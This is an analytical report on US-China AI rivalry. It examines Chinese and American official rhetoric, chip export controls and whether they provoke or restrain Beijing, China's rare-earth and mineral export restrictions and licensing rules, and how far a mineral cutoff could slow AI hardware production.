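Xi described AI as a contest four years before the first American chip controls, telling the Politburo in October 2018 that it was important for "winning the initiative in global technology competition". State broadcaster CCTV News repeated the line in *人工智能蓬勃兴起 锻造高质量发展新引擎* (July 2026), a report on AI as an engine of growth. At another Politburo session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications. The CCTV report describes farm machinery, steelmaking and delivery robots, and includes a forecast that AI-related industries will exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

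Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, made a similar point in August 2026, saying that applications would lead technical development over the next five years (Zhao and Zhou, 2026, *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间*). The plans presented alongside his remarks also included support for high-end training chips and research into world models, AI systems that learn how their surroundings behave. The emphasis on applications makes it unlikely that Beijing already treats AGI as its overriding goal, but it does not rule out a later race to AGI, since China would need such chips to compete at the frontier.

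China showed signs of greater concern in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, interpreted Xi's appearance at the World AI Conference in July as raising AI to a pillar of geopolitical strategy. The following month, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Beijing privately feared Mythos, a closed American model. A day earlier, China Daily had said in *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) that the gap in large models was largely closed. Chinese officials could hold both views, since a country can match its rival on most tasks and still fear one capability it lacks.

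The best evidence comes from an article on the dangers of AI that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in a government journal in September. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but did not accuse anyone of using the models against it.

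Chen's article shows that at least one senior official sees particular American models as a security threat, but not that he expects the United States to gain a decisive lead. The first of the six risks he listed was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours. The others included espionage, American technology controls and the effect of AI on military operations, but not an American breakthrough to AGI.

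Public writings are an imperfect guide to what leaders think. A government afraid of falling behind might hide its fear to avoid looking weak, and a security minister has reasons to stress threats. Still, the evidence fits Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Katzke and Futerman's starting assumption that governments understand what superintelligence would mean did not clearly hold for Beijing in 2026.

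### How might American rhetoric look from Beijing?

American statements are much more explicit about winning. The most alarming one is probably the congressional commission's call in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons. China has its own reasons to remember that period and what followed, including American discussions in 1963 and 1964 about attacking its first bomb programme.

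The commission only advises Congress, but presidents can make policy. A January 2025 order, reprinted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global artificial intelligence dominance". That November, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) declared that America was in "a race for global technology dominance". The administration compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, as Priyadarshini (2025) reported in *Trump Launches "Genesis Mission" to Fast-Track America's AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*. In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) promised that the United States would continue "to dominate globally".

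The policies are more modest than the language. The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up scientific research, and its stated purpose does not commit the government to building superintelligence first. "Dominance" in these texts can mean market share as well as military superiority. But a rival has to decide which meaning to prepare for, and ignoring the military one is more dangerous.

Trump added to the ambiguity in September 2026 by ordering federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order covers the same technology under the same legal definition. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are therefore ordinary AI chips. Someone who missed the change could take the rule for an attempt to keep China from superintelligence in the usual sense.

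There is little sign that Chinese experts made this mistake. Jiang Yuhao, a scholar writing in a Chinese policy journal, dismissed the new name and argued that heavy spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology sector (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). This is almost the opposite of fearing that America is about to dominate the world. Three days before Trump signed the order, on 26 September, the two governments had agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, according to the same report. Beijing evidently did not think the American position too hostile for talks to be worthwhile.

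Rhetoric probably matters less than chips and models because it takes little effort, and Xi also talks about winning a global competition. It could still make other evidence look more threatening. In the RAND framework, a state is more likely to attack if it thinks conflict is inevitable, and Chinese officials who think so can cite repeated American promises of dominance.

### The cryptography disclosure

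In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave those officials a more concrete example. On 5 December, both companies announced that their tests of unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. Their findings had prompted a warning on 2 December from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

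The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They also consulted officials "on what to disclose and when", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

Beijing could see this as an intelligence advantage for the United States. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they might affect Chinese systems as well as American ones. China's own standard for digital signatures, SM2, uses elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies have not said whether the weaknesses extend to that kind of mathematics. The NSA, which spies on China, may know what is broken, while China has to decide what to replace without knowing. Beijing must also consider that the NSA might now be able to read messages it intercepted years ago.

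Other details are more reassuring. If the US government wanted only to exploit the weaknesses, it would have preferred to keep them secret. The companies say the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption are unaffected, and those are public, so China can use them or build on the same mathematics. The most sensitive military messages may not be at risk. For nuclear command, Fearon suggests printed tables of random codes, which do not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

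Chinese state media did not treat the announcement as a threat. Xinhua's *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026) reported it neutrally on 6 December and mentioned both the early notice to Washington and the decision to withhold the methods. A single news report is weak evidence of what security officials thought. Chinese researchers were also working on related problems. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that Chinese models had helped a Finnish and Chinese team find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical. Those were in newer technologies meant to withstand future computers, whereas the American companies found flaws in encryption now in use.

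The fact that the models were unreleased should worry Beijing most. Chinese developers can test a public model to estimate how far behind they are, but not one that a company keeps to itself. After December 2026, Beijing had good reason to assume that the real gap was larger than public benchmarks suggested. As Debs and Monteiro found for nuclear programmes, a rival that cannot see an investment clearly may attack on ambiguous evidence.

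### Do controls provoke or restrain?

Some argue that chip controls provoke China because they reduce the compute it will have in a few years but do almost nothing to the missiles and hackers it has now. China's chances in a later conflict fall while its chances today stay the same, which is the condition for preventive war. Controls also close off peaceful ways of catching up, such as renting chips abroad, and suggest that Washington intends to use its lead. Proponents often cite the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which came a few months before Pearl Harbor.

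Supporters of controls reply that a weaker China would be more restrained. With less compute, it will have less capable AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and so less hope of winning. A larger American lead could also give US companies more time for safety work. And if China never gets AGI first, it will never be tempted to attack to protect a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely motive for an attack. But controls also make it more likely that the United States will have a monopoly to protect.

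The earlier three-period example can represent both arguments, with China as the declining state and the cost of war again at 0.1.

| Situation | Chance of winning now | Chance later | Fighting at once | Peace, at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Peace |
| New controls, effects still to come | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Attack |
| Controls have weakened China | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Peace |

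On these numbers, both sides are right at different times. Controls are most dangerous soon after a government imposes them, when the target expects to weaken but has not yet. The table's figure for losses from war is unrealistically low for two nuclear powers, and with a realistic figure China would choose peace in every row. But the same reasoning applies to measures such as sabotage, where a lower expected loss makes acting early more attractive.

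Loosening the controls helps only if China expects it to last. The licences of January 2026 gave Chinese companies something to lose in a conflict, but the November rule showed how quickly Washington could take back part of what it allowed. Morrison Foerster describes controls that expanded "in fits and starts" over four years, with a clear long-term trend. If Chinese leaders see the record the same way, they will treat each concession as temporary and keep building their own chips.

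The record so far does not settle the argument. China has not attacked an American AI project in four years of controls. Supporters of the controls would expect this, but nuclear deterrence or a lack of belief in AGI would explain it just as well. China's policy of technological self-reliance is older than the controls, so they cannot explain why it began. When Chen gave his warning in September 2026, China had easier legal access to American chips than a year earlier. This suggests that the abilities of American models alarmed him more than the controls did, although he complained about both.

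China's behavior when the controls change would be better evidence. If the controls provoke China, hostile acts such as intrusions into AI companies and chip plants should increase soon after each tightening and decline after a lasting relaxation. If they restrain China, such acts should become rarer or less effective as the gap in compute widens. Records of what Chinese leaders say in private would help even more, particularly whether they discuss the controls as a trade grievance or as preparation for American dominance.

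Beijing's willingness to trade away its countermeasures also helps show what it wants. If it wants chips, it should be willing to lift the countermeasures in return for access, but if it mainly wants to slow American AI, it should keep them whatever Washington offers. In November 2025, China suspended its newest rare-earth controls as the United States suspended its rule on affiliates, which looks much more like bargaining over trade than an attempt to stop a rival.

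## How has China used rare earths and other minerals in the chip dispute?

China began restricting minerals used in chipmaking in July 2023, nine months after the first of the current American chip controls. Its early restrictions were mostly a response to those controls. In 2025 it also restricted minerals in response to American tariffs, and that October it claimed control over some foreign goods that contain only traces of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce, which has kept the most far-reaching of those rules from taking effect.

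The timing of each measure is a first clue to its purpose. Wachtmeister (2025), in *China's mineral export restrictions*, gives the dates of most Chinese and American measures up to the truce. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, adds the later measures against Japan. "Dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses.

| Announced | Chinese measure | What came just before it |
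|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | American chip controls of October 2022, which the Netherlands and Japan joined in March 2023 |
| October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Tighter American chip controls, three days earlier |
| December 2023 | Ban on exporting technology for making rare-earth magnets | No obvious trigger |
| August 2024 | Licences for antimony | No obvious trigger |
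| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | New American chip controls, one day earlier |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, indium, bismuth, tellurium and molybdenum | A 10% American tariff, the same day |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | An extra 34% American tariff, two days earlier |
| July 2025 | Controls on technology for batteries and for processing lithium and gallium | No obvious trigger; China had proposed them in January |
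| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and foreign goods with Chinese rare earths in them | The American affiliates rule, ten days earlier |
| January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports that could help Japan's military | Remarks by Japan's prime minister about defending Taiwan |

### Answers to the chip controls

In 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium to any country, and its Commerce Ministry cited national security. Gallium is used in radio and power chips, and China refines about 95% of the world's supply. Wachtmeister reports that observers thought Beijing could also use the licence applications to learn who was buying what, which would help if it later wanted to tighten the restrictions.

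China announced new curbs on mineral exports to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its rules on chips and chipmaking equipment. The first clause of the Ministry of Commerce's *Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. The second bans, "in principle", sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and orders stricter checks on graphite. Anyone in any country who passes such goods on to an American buyer is also liable to legal action under the notice.

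By then, China already had laws that let it act quickly. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024) took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before the ban. The regulation lets the government forbid exports to a particular country and apply its rules to goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology. Inside Retail's *Why are China's rare earth controls rattling exporters* (2026) counts 29 new or expanded control measures since October 2020, compared with six between 2015 and 2020.

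China can block mineral exports without a formal ban by leaving licence applications unanswered. Wachtmeister found that the United States and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, faced what amounted to complete bans on some minerals before China announced any.

### Rare earths enter the tariff war

On 4 April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The licences were part of its retaliation against President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs, but they apply to buyers everywhere, and the announcement did not mention the United States, according to Battery Industry's *Snapshot of China's critical mineral export controls*. China also barred 16 American companies and organisations from receiving dual-use goods. All but one were in defence or aerospace, according to CSIS's *The Consequences of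 China's New Rare Earths Export Restrictions*.

Sanderson thinks China used the tariffs as an occasion to impose controls it already had reasons to want. The legal framework was already in place, and he sees two older aims behind it: keeping rare earths away from foreign militaries and remaining the world's main supplier of finished magnets. The choice of elements fits these aims. China controlled the elements that let magnets work at high temperatures, as in missiles and jet engines, but left out neodymium and praseodymium, which make up the bulk of most rare-earth magnets.

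Chip technology soon became part of the tariff dispute. The two governments agreed to lower their tariffs on 12 May, but Washington thought Beijing was deliberately slow to issue mineral export licences. It responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet engines to China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China's rare earth weapon changes contours of trade war battlefield* (2025). On 27 June, the two sides announced an agreement to speed up the licences, and on 3 July the United States lifted its ban on the software. China had regained access to the software by releasing minerals, but Washington had withheld it for only about five weeks.

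### How does an exporter get a licence?

A foreign company cannot apply for an ordinary Chinese mineral licence itself. Its Chinese supplier has to apply through a five-step process and needs the customer's help to do so, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Navigating China's export control license application*.

1. **Check the product.** The supplier works out whether the product is on the control list. If it is unsure, it can ask the ministry, but Inside Retail found that the ministry's published answers to exporters were vague and did not confirm whether any particular product needed a licence.
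2. **Collect the documents.** The supplier needs identity papers for its managers, the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and a certificate naming the end user and end use. The importer and end user must also declare that the use is not military. The ministry can ask for further documents, or require the customer's government to certify some of them.
3. **Wait for a decision.** The ministry has 45 working days from accepting the application. Time spent consulting experts or inspecting the end user does not count, and there is no time limit if the case goes to the State Council or the Central Military Commission.
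4. **Ship the goods.** A single-item licence is good for one export to one end user within a year. A general licence covers repeated exports for up to three years, but only suppliers with an approved record and regular customers can apply. Customs will not release the goods without a licence.
5. **Keep to the stated use.** The end user may not change the use or pass the goods to anyone else without the ministry's permission. The supplier must report how the shipment arrived and how the customer is using it.

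Export licences can take much longer than the official limit. Traders told Reuters that a licence took two to three months or more, and that a decision could involve at least five officials in up to three agencies (Jackson, 2025, *China is restricting mineral exports. How does its export control system work*). When the rare-earth licences began, the department in charge had about 60 staff. Some of the delay was therefore probably unintended, which makes it difficult for a foreign government to tell whether a particular delay is deliberate.

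The questions about end use go well beyond what the goods are for. Andrea Pratesi, whose company had applied through a supplier, told the Financial Times that the company had handed over photographs and a video of its production line, market information and its customers' names, according to Lokmat Times' *China demands sensitive business data for rare earth exports, raising global concern*. *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage* reports that some forms asked German firms for diagrams, three years of production figures and forecasts for the next three. German carmakers had to promise with each batch of magnets not to use them for military purposes.

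Sanderson argues that this gives China a better view of Western dependence than Western companies have. The information could be more useful to a government trying to slow a rival's AI than the minerals it withheld. It would show which supplier of chipmaking tools had only one source for a part, so officials could delay that supplier's licence without disrupting carmakers.

A company that does not cooperate with inspections can end up on a watch list. Its suppliers then have to submit a risk assessment with each application, and the ministry no longer has to decide within 45 days. A separate control list covers companies that break the rules or may endanger China's security, and exporters generally cannot sell them the goods.

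### What did the October 2025 rules say?

China issued six notices on 9 October 2025. One required licences to export holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium from 8 November. The products listed in *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 57 号* (2025) include optical fibre containing erbium, which amplifies light signals on long cables. Other notices covered batteries, graphite, superhard materials and equipment for processing rare earths. A notice on technology extended to the repair and upgrading of production lines, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*.

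*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) went further than any earlier Chinese rule. It required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods from one foreign country to another. The listed goods are strong magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium, parts with those magnets inside, and sputtering targets, which are pieces of material that chipmakers bombard with ions to coat a wafer. A company would need a licence in any of these cases:

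- It made the goods abroad, and the Chinese rare earths in them account for at least 0.1% of their value.
- It made the goods abroad using Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling.
- It bought the goods from China and is selling them on to a third country.

A German firm selling a $500 motor part to a Dutch maker of chip equipment would need Beijing's permission if the part's magnets contained 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.1% of the price. It would also have to declare the Chinese share to the buyer, so that the buyer knew the rule applied if it re-exported the part. The comparable American threshold is usually 25%, though it is zero for some chipmaking equipment. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, found the Chinese terms similar to the American ones but noted that the Chinese rules covered many commercial goods regardless of their relevance to security.

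The rule would probably not cover finished AI chips. Its list includes parts that contain magnets, but not products made with sputtering targets. A chip that sells for $30,000 would also have to contain $30 of the listed rare earths to reach the threshold, far more than is plausible. The rule would affect AI through the coating materials that fabs use and the magnets inside their machines.

The notice treats applications differently depending on who will use the goods and for what:

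| End user or purpose | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign militaries; companies on the control or watch list and subsidiaries in which they hold at least 50% | Refusal in principle |
| Weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military use or improving potential military capabilities | Refusal in principle |
| Research on or production of logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers | Case by case |
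| Equipment and materials for making or testing those chips | Case by case |
| Research on AI with potential military uses | Case by case |
| Emergency medicine and disaster relief | No licence, but notice to the ministry |

Logic chips are processors, and the 14-nanometre limit covers every leading AI chip. The 256-layer limit applies to flash memory and would not cover high-bandwidth memory, which has far fewer layers. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* calls these descriptions almost identical to those in American controls. That is true for processors, but the 2022 American rule set its limit for flash memory at 128 layers.

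Unlike outright refusal, case-by-case review lets the ministry approve or reject each application. A developer of advanced AI could not easily know which treatment to expect, because almost any capable model has potential military uses and might also improve "potential military capabilities". The ministry could approve supplies for an American fab while relations were good and refuse them later without changing the rule.

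### From the affiliates rule to the Busan truce

In mid-September 2025, relations seemed to be improving. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 19 September and agreed to meet in South Korea at the end of October. Ten days later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its affiliates rule, which covered any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted firms.

The rule applied to Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes huge numbers of diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of them for cars. The United States had blacklisted its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024. Dutch court documents later showed that American officials had warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to qualify for an exemption. On 30 September, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, citing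 the risk that Europe would lose the company's technology and production. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese branch from exporting finished chips. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its European-made chips to China for packaging, so the ban stopped many of its European customers from getting those chips. Honda stopped production at a car plant in Mexico before the end of the month. China began granting exemptions in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the company's European and Chinese branches remained in dispute over wafers, payment and control.

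The Nexperia case matters because China withheld a stage of chip production, packaging, instead of a mineral, though it was responding to a Dutch measure rather than an American one. Carmakers kept small stocks of the chips, which cost a few cents each, and the shortage reached their factories within weeks. Nexperia's chips do not run AI models, and AI processors do not depend on Chinese packaging in this way, but the servers and power equipment around them also need many cheap components.

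The rare-earth notices followed on 9 October. The next day Trump threatened controls on critical software and an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and suggested that he might cancel his meeting with Xi. Both sides negotiated instead. In *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, Baskaran (2025) had already interpreted the notices as a way to gain leverage before the meeting. The start dates support that view because they left time for a deal. The new elements would need licences from 8 November, and the 0.1% rule would begin on 1 December.

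Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October and agreed a one-year truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and its port fees on Chinese ships, and halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China suspended the six October notices on 7 November and the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States two days later. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for these minerals, rare earths and graphite, and called this the effective removal of controls dating back to 2023. But China kept the licensing system, so it could stop issuing licences again.

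Analysts disagree about what prompted the October rules. Sanderson says they were clearly a reaction to tariffs. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, treats them as retaliation for the affiliates rule and credits Beijing's threat with getting that rule paused. The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (2025), reads them as both a targeted response to recent American restrictions and a further step in building China's export control system.

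Camba has the better explanation of the timing. The largest tariffs had been on hold since May, while the affiliates rule was only ten days old. The Chinese notice used the same 50% ownership test, and in November each government suspended its rule in return for the other doing the same. But Chinese officials are unlikely to have drafted six notices with long technical lists in ten days. They probably had the notices ready, and the affiliates rule gave them a reason to issue them before the summit.

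China appears to have restricted gallium, germanium and graphite in response to chip controls, and to have imposed its February and April 2025 curbs in response to tariffs. Chip controls also appear to have been the main trigger for the October 2025 measures. The distinction mattered less once bargaining began, because each side bargained with whatever measures it had. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* blames both tariffs and chip controls for the 2025 restrictions, and argues that Washington has repeatedly held back its own economic weapons, including export controls on AI technology, because of China's minerals. Used this way, minerals protect China's access to chips more than they slow American AI.

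### What remains in force?

China renewed both suspensions in November 2026, for only two months each. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported the first extension on 9 November, the day before the October rules would have returned. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported the second on 24 November, with the ban on military sales still in place. The April licences also continue, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

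| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 rules, including those on foreign goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the American military or for military use | In force |

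The second extension came a week after China threatened countermeasures against the new American rule on rented computing. Trump and Xi had met in the meantime, and The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that it showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also kept pressure on the United States, since China could respond to another American rule by letting the suspensions lapse in January.

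China has not offered to give up the April licences, and Sanderson expects it to keep them whatever happens in the trade talks. The line between civilian and military use is vague enough to give officials a reason to refuse almost any buyer. China says it promptly approves civilian applications, but the results have varied by country. According to CSIS, magnet shipments to Europe in November 2025, just after the truce, were 60% higher than a year earlier, while American imports fell by 11%.

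China treated Japan more harshly. In January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for any purpose that could strengthen Japan's armed forces. A month later it put 20 Japanese companies and organisations on its control list and another 20 on its watch list, including the magnet maker TDK. The dispute did not start over chips or tariffs, and China's truce with Washington did not protect Japan.

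Of China's measures, the October rule on foreign goods comes closest to a control on AI itself, but its 0.1% test has never been in force. No foreign fab has had to ask Beijing for permission under that test, so there are no decisions showing how the ministry would use its discretion over advanced chips and military AI.

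## How far could a mineral cutoff slow AI?

A cutoff of Chinese minerals would probably delay new AI hardware by months, and it would do more damage to the production of jet engines, weapons and cars. Finished data centres would keep running. The best evidence comes from yttrium, a rare earth whose price in Europe rose more than a hundredfold between late 2024 and late 2026. Some factories ran out of it, but chipmakers still reported no stoppages.

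### Where the minerals go

Most of these materials are used in the machines that make chips or in the equipment around them. Etching tools, for example, carve circuits with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also erodes the inside of the machine. Flakes from the eroded surfaces can fall on the wafer and ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium compounds, according to 王 (2026) in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha.

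A fab that runs short of fresh coatings loses efficiency before it stops production. In November 2025, Jackson, Lampert and colleagues at Reuters quoted the head of an American chip company who expected longer production times, higher costs and less efficient equipment, but no immediate shutdowns.

| Stage | Material | What it does | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching tools | Yttrium | Protects parts from plasma | None ready for the most exposed parts |
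| Motors in chipmaking tools | Neodymium, dysprosium, terbium | Strong magnets for fast, precise movement | Weaker magnets, with a redesigned motor |
| Polishing wafers | Cerium | Smooths each layer | Other abrasives for some layers; cerium is also easier to find outside China |
| Processors | Germanium | Very thin silicon-germanium layers in transistors | None without changing the manufacturing process |
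| Optical links | Germanium, gallium | Fibre cores and some lasers | Copper cable, over short distances only |
| Power equipment | Gallium | Compact, efficient converters | Silicon, with more heat and bulk |
| Cooling | Neodymium | Magnets in some fans and pumps | Larger motors without rare earths |

These minerals are produced and traded in small quantities. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (US Geological Survey, 2024) puts world production in 2022 at 638 tonnes of gallium and 210 tonnes of germanium. The United States imported about 470 tonnes of yttrium products in 2024 for all purposes. That much yttrium oxide would cost about $540 million at the European price of November 2026, roughly $1.15 million a tonne, and about $4 million in China. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres could pay the higher price,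 so a cutoff would slow them much only if it made the material unobtainable.

### Weapons, engines and cars

Other industries are more exposed to a mineral cutoff than AI is. More than 28,000 components in nearly 1,400 American weapons systems contain four critical minerals whose supply China dominates, according to The Star's *Pentagon’s tougher China mineral rules risk disrupting US weapons supply* (2026). Jet engine blades need regular yttrium coatings to keep them from melting. An electric car needs far more magnet material than a server, and a magnet shortage closed Ford's Chicago plant for a week in May 2025.

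This matters for AI because these industries compete for the same material. Suppose chipmaking takes a fifth of a country's yttrium and a cutoff removes 70% of the supply. The remaining 30% would still cover chipmaking if toolmakers could outbid everyone else. But a government short of jet engines could give its air force priority over higher bidders. Some suppliers also choose which customers to serve first. Lampert, Chen and colleagues reported for Reuters in February 2026 that one North American coating firm was turning away smaller and overseas customers to save yttrium for larger ones, including engine makers.

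The same report describes shortages of scandium, of which the world produces only several tens of tonnes a year. American chipmakers had recently faced delays in getting new licences from China, and a US official suspected that China was targeting the chip industry. The components most at risk were those for 5G phones and base stations, but scandium is also used in advanced packaging, so a shortage could affect AI chips too.

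### Estimates of the economic loss

The USGS study is the most detailed estimate of how a gallium and germanium cutoff would affect the American economy. It assumes that China stops all net exports of both metals to the world for a year.

The first step is to find the price at which buyers outside China would use no more than the remaining supply. USGS estimated that gallium has a price elasticity of demand of −0.53, so buyers cut back fairly little as the price rises. If the price rose to 2.58 times its old level, their use would be multiplied by 2.58^−0.53, or about 0.605, which gives the study's predicted fall of 39.5%. Germanium use would fall by only 5.5%, partly because existing stocks could replace up to 58% of China's exports.

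The model's second step uses a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another to find the pattern of output closest to normal that the reduced supply would allow.

| Cutoff | Loss of US GDP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The gallium loss is about 0.013% of American GDP, and nearly half of it falls on the chip industry. Higher prices account for only 6.1% of the total loss. The rest comes from products that companies can't make, because lacking a few dollars' worth of gallium can stop them from making a much more valuable device.

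These figures are a poor guide to the effect on AI. The model treats chipmaking as one industry, so it does not separate AI processors from phone components, and it leaves out losses in Taiwan, where most advanced processors are made. Its data come from 2021 and 2022, before the boom in data centres raised demand for fibre. A $3.4 billion loss would be trivial for the United States as a whole, but it could still involve a serious delay in the supply of optical links.

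The price estimate may also be too low. By November 2026, gallium cost 12 times as much outside China as inside, according to Bloomberg figures that 王 cites. The gap suggests that buyers had more trouble finding gallium than the model implies, though it doesn't measure how much the price rose. The US defence stockpile would have helped little, since in 2023 it held germanium but no gallium, according to United Nations University.

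### What happened when supplies ran short

China exported 17 tonnes of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months after it began requiring licences in April 2025, down from 333 tonnes in the eight months before. Two North American coating firms told Lampert and colleagues that they had paused production for lack of yttrium. The shortage had not yet reduced output of jet engines or chips.

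Japan then faced a harsher test, receiving 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide from China in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. It bought more from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, but its total imports fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. Even so, the memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected so far. 王 points out that yttrium passes through several companies between a trader and a chip plant, and that large customers often hold their own stocks.

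Another reason chip plants kept running is that China restricts yttrium oxide but lets exporters sell some finished coating powders without a licence. A Japanese toolmaker that cannot get coatings from its usual supplier may therefore be able to buy the powder from China. *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (吳, 2026) cites a Nikkei newspaper analysis describing this as a deliberate strategy of withholding raw materials while selling finished products. Such a policy takes business from Japanese materials companies and makes their customers more dependent on China, but it does not slow AI much unless China stops selling the powder too.

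A cutoff would also hurt China. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, had planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coatings in Japan and sell them to Chinese makers of chip equipment. In August 2026, its president said the company had no yttrium to spare for exports to China.

The loss of Chinese tungsten did more damage. Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride gas to make some of the metal connections inside chips. Japanese companies make this gas from high-purity tungsten powder, and Chinese shipments of the powder reportedly fell to zero in early 2026. The companies kept going for about five months and then failed to find another source, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. Companies in South Korea and China also make the gas, so a halt in Japan would not necessarily close a chip plant. But the case shows that a supplier can cope with a cutoff for months and then suddenly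 have nothing to sell.

### How long would a shortage last?

If a country has six months' stock of a mineral and no other supply until a new refinery opens in thirty months, it will go without the mineral for twenty-four months.

Recycling, existing producers elsewhere and goods diverted through third countries would reduce the shortfall. If they meet 40% of normal needs, the stock covers the other 60% and lasts ten months. For the next twenty months, factories get 40% of what they need, so they miss twelve months' worth of supply instead of twenty-four.

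| Other supply, as a share of need | Stock runs out after | Length of shortage | Supply missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 24 months | 24 months' worth |
| 40% | 10 months | 20 months | 12 months' worth |
| Two thirds | 18 months | 12 months | 4 months' worth |
| 80% | 30 months | None | None |

The price agency Argus estimated in August 2026 that Japanese manufacturers could secure about two thirds of the rare earths they needed, according to Caixin's *Japan Faces Heavy Rare-Earth Shortage as China Curbs Supply* (2026). But the share varied widely between materials, and for Chinese dysprosium and terbium products it was zero in the first half of the year.

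The stock estimate is probably the least reliable number in any such calculation. In November 2025, six industry sources gave Jackson and colleagues estimates of yttrium stocks outside China that ranged from one to twelve months' consumption. Rationing matters as much as the size of the stock. If chipmaking needed a fifth of the supply and had the whole six-month stock to itself, the stock would last thirty months and there would be no gap. In practice, each company keeps its stock for itself and doesn't know how much the others have.

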